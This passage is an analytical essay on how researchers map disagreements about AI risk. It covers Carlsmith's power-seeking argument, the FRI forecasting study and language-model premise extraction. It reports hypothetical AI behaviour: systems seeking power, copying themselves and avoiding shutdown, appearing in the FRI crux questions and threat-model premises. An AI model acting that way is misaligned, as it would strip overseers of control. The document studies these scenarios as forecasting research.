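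The model begins with analogies and general prior beliefs about intelligence because many later estimates depend on them. Someone who extends a trend in AI progress, for instance, takes a position on how hardware and software will develop without having an explicit theory of either. Issa Rice, who co-wrote this part of the model, complains in notes titled *List of disagreements in AI safety* that the debates use very few examples, mainly the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Rice found that the disagreements often seem to come down to intuitions, which are hard to examine from outside.

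A shared analogy can also link predictions that look separate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a small change in the brain produced the huge gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. If it did, they give an 80% chance that AI will improve suddenly, and an 80% chance that one project will get far ahead of the others. If it didn't, they give each prediction 20%. Either prediction then has a probability of 50% overall, and a model that treated them as unrelated would give a 25% chance of both. If only the analogy connects them, the correct figure is

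$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

A model with a box for the analogy represents this correctly. It also lets two people who disagree about both predictions see that they may have a single disagreement, about the analogy.

### The numbers that never came

Like Sherman Kent's analysts, the team soon ran into trouble with definitions, because experts cannot usefully say when high-level machine intelligence will arrive if they mean different things by the term or reject it. Manheim suspected that many of the field's disagreements might be confusions about definitions. Choosing experts was also difficult. Researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimiser, roughly a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and the team expected that people who weren't already worried about such systems couldn't give useful answers. But a survey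 limited to people who know the term would mostly reach those who share the assumptions behind it.

So the team started with words instead of numbers. Participants sorted cards with terms from AI safety into piles, explained their choices aloud, and could add a card if something was missing. By late 2021 the team had tried this only among its own members and had not decided how to summarise the results. The 2022 report describes software that can incorporate probabilities, but the team does not seem to have published a set of expert estimates since. Valentin Meyer writes in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis, that MTAIR gathered estimates through structured expert interviews, but this does not fit the team's own account.

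Narrower subjects have proved easier. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a recent project on cyberattacks, breaks each risk into specific scenarios and asks experts how much AI would change particular factors. One critic asked whether it would be more accurate to describe a model's abilities to the experts and ask them directly for the expected annual damage. Jakub Krys, a member of the project, replied that in the team's experience experts give better answers to the more detailed questions, but acknowledged that a modeller must also be able to combine the answers reliably. MTAIR would also need good answers and a reliable way to combine them, but its questions are much vaguer, and its experts would lack the records of past attacks that cybersecurity experts can draw on.

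### Automating the work

Meyer (2025) estimates that the MTAIR team spent 200 to 400 expert-hours formalising one argument by hand. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system meant to avoid that labour by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of uncertain events joined by arrows. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. A program can use these tables to calculate how learning or changing one event's outcome affects the probabilities of the others.

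AMTAIR first uses a language model to list the claims in a text and which claims influence which others. It then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and a language model answers each question from the text.

Meyer's main example is an earlier report on power-seeking AI in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Meyer's chapter breaks the argument into six premises, and the probability given to each assumes that the premises before it are true.

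| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 there will be highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 0.65 |
| Aligned systems of this kind will be harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use | 0.40 |
| People will deploy misaligned systems | 0.70 |
| Those systems will seek power in high-impact ways | 0.65 |
| They will permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 |
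| This will be an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is about 4.5%, which Meyer rounds to 5%. The same chapter contains a second list of six premises with different wording and probabilities, which shows how easily even an argument that its author wrote as a numbered chain can be recorded in two incompatible ways. Meyer gives the second list the same total, although its probabilities multiply to 6.4%.

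Meyer then uses the model to evaluate a policy of compulsory safety certification before deployment. By analogy with regulation in other fields, Meyer supposes that certification would be 80–90% effective and would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 0.70 to between 0.10 and 0.20. This lowers the model's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. But the model multiplies six probabilities together, so cutting one by three quarters cuts the result by the same proportion. The estimated reduction in risk therefore comes entirely from Meyer's guess about how well certification works.

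That guess contains the number Ana and Ben failed to discuss, the probability that an unsafe system would pass a test. Suppose developers may deploy only systems that pass, and the other probabilities stay the same. Ana put this probability at 0.3, so on her view certification lowers the risk from 4.5% to 1.3%, close to Meyer's figure. Ben put it at 0.95, so on his view the risk falls only to 4.3%. They could agree on every box and arrow in the network and still disagree about the policy, because their crux is the value of this probability.

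### How accurate is the extraction?

To see how much people's conversions would vary, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who have experience in formal logic and argument analysis, to convert a paper on the risks of near-term AI by hand. They worked independently for four to six hours each, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. In *Appendix M*, Meyer reports that the two agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal relationships. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

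Meyer reports an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for AMTAIR's recovery of the structure of well-organised arguments. F1 combines how much of the output is correct with how much of the correct structure the system finds, and has a maximum of 1. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. The system's probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases.

These figures need caution, because the main text of the thesis describes comprehensive validation as future work and discusses what an assessment "would likely reveal". The benchmark is also small, with only two extractors. An error of 0.15 matters a great deal when six numbers are multiplied. If every probability in the table were 0.15 lower, the product would be 0.7%, and if every one were 0.15 higher, capped at 1, it would be 16%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a system that assigns too high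 a probability to "likely" will tend to do so throughout a text.

Meyer's *AMTAIR* shows how this can happen with a textbook example. According to the input text, people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and the network gives the sprinkler a 1% chance of running in the rain. Few people would take "usually" to mean 99 times out of 100. When a text gives no clue about a probability, the system uses the least informative assumption, which is 50% for an isolated yes-or-no question. A user who sees only the finished network could mistake that default for the author's opinion.

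Unstated premises cause a deeper difficulty. According to Meyer's *Appendix L*, an early version of the instructions led the language model to invent claims to make an argument look complete. A later version restricted it to claims explicitly made in the text, but it then had trouble with implied relationships. The final instructions require it to make explicit what is implicit without imposing its own interpretation. Any critic who fills in someone else's unstated premises faces the same problem, and better-worded instructions can't remove it. In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer concedes that the system still misses connections that human readers infer from background knowledge. For example, it might record that alignment is possible and that companies have incentives to neglect safety, but miss the author's point that the incentives threaten the alignment work. Other researchers have since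 used language models to look for unstated premises directly, including in large collections of recorded speech.

### Premises that get no box

These maps can include only premises that someone has stated. Cottier and Shah relied on recent discussions, MTAIR on a literature review and expert advice, and AMTAIR on one text at a time. A premise that everyone in the debate accepts is therefore the least likely to appear, even if the whole argument depends on it.

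Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram leaves out complexity of value and Goodhart's Curse, the usual reasons for thinking that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. Carlsmith disputes this for the limited systems he would like people to build, but someone with his view would find no box in the diagram for recording the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a similar problem, because the diagram includes recursive self-improvement but not the outside bottlenecks on which their argument depends.

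Leaving out agreed premises was reasonable in a diagram for AI safety researchers, who would gain little from boxes they all marked "yes". But the omission makes the map much less useful to anyone trying to understand why outsiders disagree. The MTAIR team recognized this problem and asked readers to report anything they thought was obvious, since others might dispute it. However, people seldom notice their most basic assumptions, and anyone who rejects those assumptions is less likely to read a long series of posts about the model.

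Even a premise that an author states may not get its own box in a diagram. In *Appendix M*, Meyer gives a two-sentence argument that advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, which could be catastrophic "without careful alignment". One reasonable reader draws a single chain from advanced AI to unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another makes the failure of alignment a separate box. Only the second diagram prompts people to ask how likely that failure is.

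Maps can still reveal assumptions. Cottier and Shah based their question about whether capable systems become rational agents on an idea that David Krueger had recently named "convergent rationality". They thought it was a common assumption, and noticed that people were unsure whether it was a theoretical claim or only a way of describing AI systems. Because the diagram gave the idea its own box, people could disagree about it separately from whether anyone would build agents on purpose.

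There is much less evidence that a map has changed anyone's mind. More than 30 later posts and comments link to the Cottier–Shah diagram, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Long-Term Future Fund funded MTAIR, but neither team reports a researcher who switched agendas or a funder who moved money after using its map. In October 2021, a reader who had been using the Cottier–Shah diagram to analyse technology companies found several arrows missing and began to rebuild it in other software. The reader asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's thinking or plans, and nobody answered. Meyer's case that such models would improve group reasoning is theoretical.

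Rice's formula for MIRI's agenda covered only one part of the debate, but it drew more specific answers because it described people's own reasons, and they could say where it was wrong. To test whether larger maps help, someone could record researchers' estimates and research priorities, show a map to half of them, and ask everyone again a few months later.

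## The Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes that could be tested by 2030

Nobody seems to have tested whether a crux map changes minds, but in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tested something similar. It recorded people's estimates of the risk from AI, paid them to spend eight weeks looking for the cruxes of their disagreement, and then asked for their estimates again. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design questions meant to settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

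FRI had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments, so FRI recruited fewer people for the new project and asked for more of their time.

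The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two AI experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put it above 10%. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists in three seminars. Both groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

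The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

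Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to talk about regulation.

### Measuring how good a crux is

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on four others. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would give to catastrophe after a "yes". FRI then calculated the probability they would give to catastrophe after a "no".

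Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did. Their estimate if it doesn't happen has to be 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

A crux in the strict sense would change the person's conclusion. FRI instead measured how far an answer would move someone's estimate on average, and called this the question's value of information (VOI). Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the question. Then

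$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big) + P(\lnot C)\,D\big(P(U|\lnot C),P(U)\big)$$

where D measures the distance of a new estimate p from an old estimate q:

$$D(p,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives a lot of weight to changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted that weighting because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%.

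In the example, a "yes" moves the estimate by a distance of 0.054 and a "no" by 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.244 for the same person. The question therefore scores about 5% as high as the crystal ball, roughly the same as the median concerned participant's own best question. The median sceptic's best question scored 9.5% as high as a crystal ball, but a crystal ball scores lower for someone who is already nearly certain.

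These figures support Lewis's objection to double crux, which is that a careful person's view on a difficult subject rarely depends on any single claim. However, all but one of FRI's questions had a 2030 deadline, so FRI could have missed a decisive crux about later events.

The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), concerns pairs of people. It is the gap between their estimates now, minus the gap they should expect once they know the answer:

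$$\text{VOD} = G - \big[\pi\,G_{C} + (1-\pi)\,G_{\lnot C}\big]$$

If the two people's estimates are a and b, the gap G is D(a,b) + D(b,a). The other two gaps use their estimates after a "yes" and after a "no". FRI calculated the weight π by combining their probabilities of a "yes" using the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, they should expect to disagree less after learning the answer, or more if it is negative.

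FRI's imaginary example of an excellent question involves Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement about the risk comes almost entirely from this difference, so they would nearly agree once they knew whether the growth had happened.

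As with a double crux, a question can have a positive value of discrimination only if the two people disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If they agreed, each person's two possible later estimates would average out to their present one, and the expected gap between them could not shrink.

### The best shared crux

The strongest shared crux was whether the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

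FRI calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and described the median pair under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if an evaluator reports the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
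| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Using a compromise probability of about 22% for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to narrow by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. They calculated that percentage on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the 22.7 points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

The expected narrowing also depends on whose probabilities one uses. The gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's but falls to 20.9 under Blake's, because Blake thinks the reassuring result is more likely than Yael does.

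Blake and Yael would both become more worried if the finding were made and less worried if it were not, but Yael's estimate would move much further. Their estimates would therefore move closer together mainly if the finding were not made, because Yael's would fall. The median sceptic would react to the finding more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance.

This was still the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting two versions of the question. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, was best for only seven. But some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time.

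### Why the two groups needed different evidence

The table shows the questions resolving by 2030 that ranked highest for either group. Each percentage is the group's median when comparing the question with a crystal ball. These percentages are lower than the figures for people's own best questions because members of the same group often had different best questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
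|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
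| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| An AI deliberately sways an election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| The US and China join a body for AI safety standards that understands extreme risks | 0.71% | 0.03% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment was solvable. Both groups gave an accepted solution in principle a 5% chance of arriving. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, or could kill everybody if they did, so they wanted to see a weapon or an actual case of harmful behaviour.

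Rosenberg and colleagues saw no overlap between the two groups' top questions, apart from each group's interest in its own peers. But they ranked the questions by absolute value of information. When the questions are ranked by their value as a share of the value of knowing the outcome for certain, the evaluator question comes second for the sceptics, so the two groups' concerns overlap more than the absolute ranking suggests.

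Both groups' top question was whether people like them would change their minds. The researchers think the participants probably didn't plan simply to defer to their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust become more worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But this kind of crux doesn't identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so they were partly predicting what would persuade people like themselves.

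Such a crux can also push the groups further apart. The forecast of Riley, a concerned participant, would fall from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The forecast of Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, Riley and Claire should expect to disagree more after 2030 than in 2023.

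Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. Explosive growth, defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a year by 2070, mattered far more to the concerned group. If it happened, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

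### A slower world, or a different one

FRI had four hypotheses about why the two sides disagreed. The first was that the groups had not engaged with or understood each other. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side, and their summaries of the opposing arguments largely matched what the other side wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the hypothesis in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

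Failing to agree after such an effort is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but no single question explained more than a small part of their disagreement about 2100. A combination of events might explain more, but FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once.

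The third hypothesis, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this only by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar reasons for expecting AI to change the world slowly.

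FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group thought most of the risk came before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the whole period.

These figures are closer together because the question was changed to include less extreme disasters and to look further ahead. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by 2100, the concerned group's median was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%, less than five times apart. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from including less extreme disasters.

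The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought it would be extraordinary for a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years to die out within a century. The concerned group started from the observation that other large animals often died out after humans arrived. They thought it would be extraordinary for people to survive alongside something much more intelligent.

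The groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought theories about complex events usually turn out to be wrong. The concerned group relied more on such theories because they thought AI was too different from earlier technologies for historical averages to help much.

Yet both sides multiplied probabilities in the same way. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five and about 97% if survival does. The result depends on which outcome each side treats as the default, and multiplying more carefully won't show which default is right.

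Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why people's starting views differ so much, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. Later attempts to extract premises with language models point to similar differences.

### Objections to the study

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. The reader broadly shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also found the question about AI displacing humans unclear, because it might include people who willingly follow good advice from AI or who gradually merge with it.

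FRI's wider survey partly addresses the point about extinction. FRI also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%. This gap is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe but still very large, so the groups were not just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive. FRI acknowledged that participants might not regard displacement by AI as bad, which makes the 405-year difference between the groups hard to interpret.

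The way FRI chose participants limits how far the results generalize. It selected people because they disagreed strongly, and found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. With only 11 people in each group, most of the question rankings could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that members of the same group often disagreed. They argue that they needed a small group of capable people to get serious engagement. That is a reasonable defence of a study about why well-informed people disagree, but it doesn't make the medians representative of AI experts or forecasters.

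The 2030 deadline kept the questions testable but excluded the events that might matter most. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that seven years may be too short to learn much about 2100. They also point out that, mathematically, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, so a sceptic's expected change of mind must be small. The researchers invited readers to propose better questions, but added that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

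The forecasts were also fragile. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two increasingly deadly AI disasters, they gave a median probability of catastrophe of 37% if the answer was "yes". When they spent an hour, the median was 17%. A sceptic and a concerned participant may also picture different events when they imagine a "yes". If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, one may imagine a harmless technicality and the other a system defying a government. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, even though they would react to the same event in the same way.

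People may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered those estimates substantially during the project because of growing political attention to AI risk.

A reader of another copy of FRI's summary objected to part of the test for self-copying. A frontier model needs specialised hardware and servers, so the reader thought meeting this condition would require the abilities of a team of human engineers. If so, a "no" in 2030 would be less reassuring than the concerned group expected, because a model could be dangerous in other ways long before it could pass the test.

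### Where the questions stand in late 2026

Most of the leading questions are still open. The sceptics' top two depend on what superforecasters say in 2030, and the evaluator question runs until the end of that year. In October 2026, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR therefore does not seem to have concluded that leading models have all three dangerous abilities. This gives Yael some reason to be slightly less worried, but most of the expected change would come only if the deadline passed without such a finding.

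AI progress in mathematics should hardly affect the dispute. FRI asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

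### Do sceptical experts just not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation for some of the scepticism. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how familiar they were with technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

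Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Those in the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

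Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. "Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

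Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

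Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI for comparison. Their views barely changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. Respondents read for only a few minutes, but FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours, learned the arguments well enough to summarise them, and still ended with nearly the same estimate they started with.

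The two explanations can both be true if they apply to different people. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine-learning experts have never considered whether an AI would resist being turned off, but it cannot explain much of the disagreement between FRI's two groups, who knew the arguments and differed over whether to trust arguments of that kind. Teaching the concepts more widely might therefore give more experts an informed opinion without bringing those opinions much closer together.

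## Language models that extract unstated premises and help opponents find a test

The Forecasting Research Institute needed 22 willing participants and eight weeks to study one disagreement. Most people who argue about AI in public will never agree to have their cruxes studied this way, but there are long recordings of many of them arguing. Language models can go through hundreds of hours of these recordings and list each speaker's premises, including the unstated ones.

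In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours and whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. They used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they could not obtain.

### From a conversation to a chain of premises

The system, called PEEL, turns each interview into a set of arguments and then compares the arguments of guests who disagree.

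1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. From the summary, they list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. They mark every premise as explicit or implicit, give it one of five types, and record which premises work together.
3. They sort the conclusions by topic and label each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
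4. Within a topic, they compare every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and ask whether the same person could hold both. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
5. For the remaining pairs, they look for divergences, which are places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing.
6. They ask whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it would, it is derivative. If it would remain even after they had settled all the others, it is a root divergence.

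DeepSeek and Claude separately do each of these tasks. GPT-4.1 then compares their answers with the source material and makes the final decision.

The five types of premise are easiest to see in examples from the podcast:

- A factual premise states what is or was the case. The economist Paul Krugman said that he did not see robots taking all our jobs.
- A forecast states what will happen. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them.
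- A causal premise states that one thing leads to another. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to find security flaws would be able to reach the internet.
- A definitional premise states what counts as what. The investor Marc Andreessen classes claims that nobody could test as religious speculation.
- An evaluative premise states that something is good or bad. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, considers it desirable for people to move from worse jobs to better ones.

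PEEL supplies implicit premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent and working out what else they would have to believe. A human critic does the same with an argument that leaves a premise unstated. AMTAIR's instructions to make the implicit explicit raised the same difficulty.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The main example is a disagreement between LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared separately on the podcast. LeCun concludes that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development. He expects engineers to build systems about as smart as a cat before they build anything smarter, and to add guardrails as they go. He points out that nobody began with a general theory of turbojet safety. Engineers refined the designs over decades, and the better engines were also safer. If some AI systems go rogue, he expects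 people to use good ones against them.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, can't provide complete certainty about a system that rewrites itself. Humanity would also get no second chance after a failure, unlike someone who can replace a hacked bank card.

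PEEL found seven divergences between these arguments and classified three as roots:

- a forecast, about whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- a causal claim, about whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, which would make failures recoverable
- a factual claim, about whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance

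It classified the other four as consequences of the first. They concern the value of step-by-step guardrails, whether obedience can be built in, whether better systems are safer, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the right analogy. Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy share the relevant values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and that their dispute comes down to three questions that people could research.

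None of the three is necessarily a crux. A root divergence remains when the speakers have settled everything else, but settling it might not change anyone's conclusion. According to PEEL, LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, so he could lose one and still reach it by the other two.

### What the speakers disagreed about

PEEL found 1,943 relevant conclusions in the podcast, and 76% of them depended on at least one implicit premise, but not every implicit premise is a substantive hidden assumption. In Andreessen's argument that existential risk from AI is unfounded speculation, PEEL marked six of the ten premises as implicit. One of them, that a claim about AI destroying humanity is extraordinary, is a real assumption that his opponents would reject. At least three of the others only spell out consequences of what he had already said. For example, he said that the arguments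 can't be tested and that untestable claims are speculation, and PEEL added the premise that the arguments are speculation.

Some types of premise go unstated much more often than others. The first column of figures below covers the whole podcast, and the other two cover only the pairs of arguments that disagree about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share left implicit | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
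|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definitional | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Evaluative | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The last two columns show that forecasts cause root divergences about 2.4 times as often as their share of the premises would suggest, causal premises about 1.4 times as often, and facts only half as often. Causal premises matter most to anyone looking for hidden cruxes, because they cause the most disagreement overall and speakers leave about a third of them unsaid, whereas they nearly always state their forecasts.

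The low figure for facts needs careful interpretation because PEEL counts a factual divergence only when two speakers contradict each other about the same thing. LeCun mentioned that even countries avoid using bioweapons, and Yampolskiy mentioned that perpetual motion is impossible. Each could accept the other's fact, so PEEL correctly finds no conflict, but they may still disagree about which fact is relevant. The CFAR instructor who answered Lewis observed that many stubborn disagreements are of this kind.

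The types are also uncertain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that AI systems built to become intimate with people are psychological and social "weapons of mass destruction". PEEL classified this claim as factual, but many readers would call it a value judgement about how bad such systems are. If the models often classify value judgements as factual, value disagreements are more common than the table suggests.

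The results for other topics give some reason to think that the method can detect disagreements about values. In arguments about AI and human relationships, evaluative premises made up 33% of all divergences. This was higher than their share of what people said, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, reported that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any such measurement, but thought that human company was preferable anyway. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root divergences were forecasts.

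The topics also differed in how often the two sides actually disagreed. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, and 82% of the pairs about existential risk were incompatible, compared with only 26% of those about relationships. For example, someone can think both that AI companions will help lonely people and that they will damage some marriages.

Pessimistic conclusions had about half a premise more than neutral ones, on average, after the researchers controlled for topic, profession and date. The optimists' arguments were nearly as long as the pessimists', at least on this podcast, although FRI's sceptics distrusted the case for AI risk partly because it had many steps.

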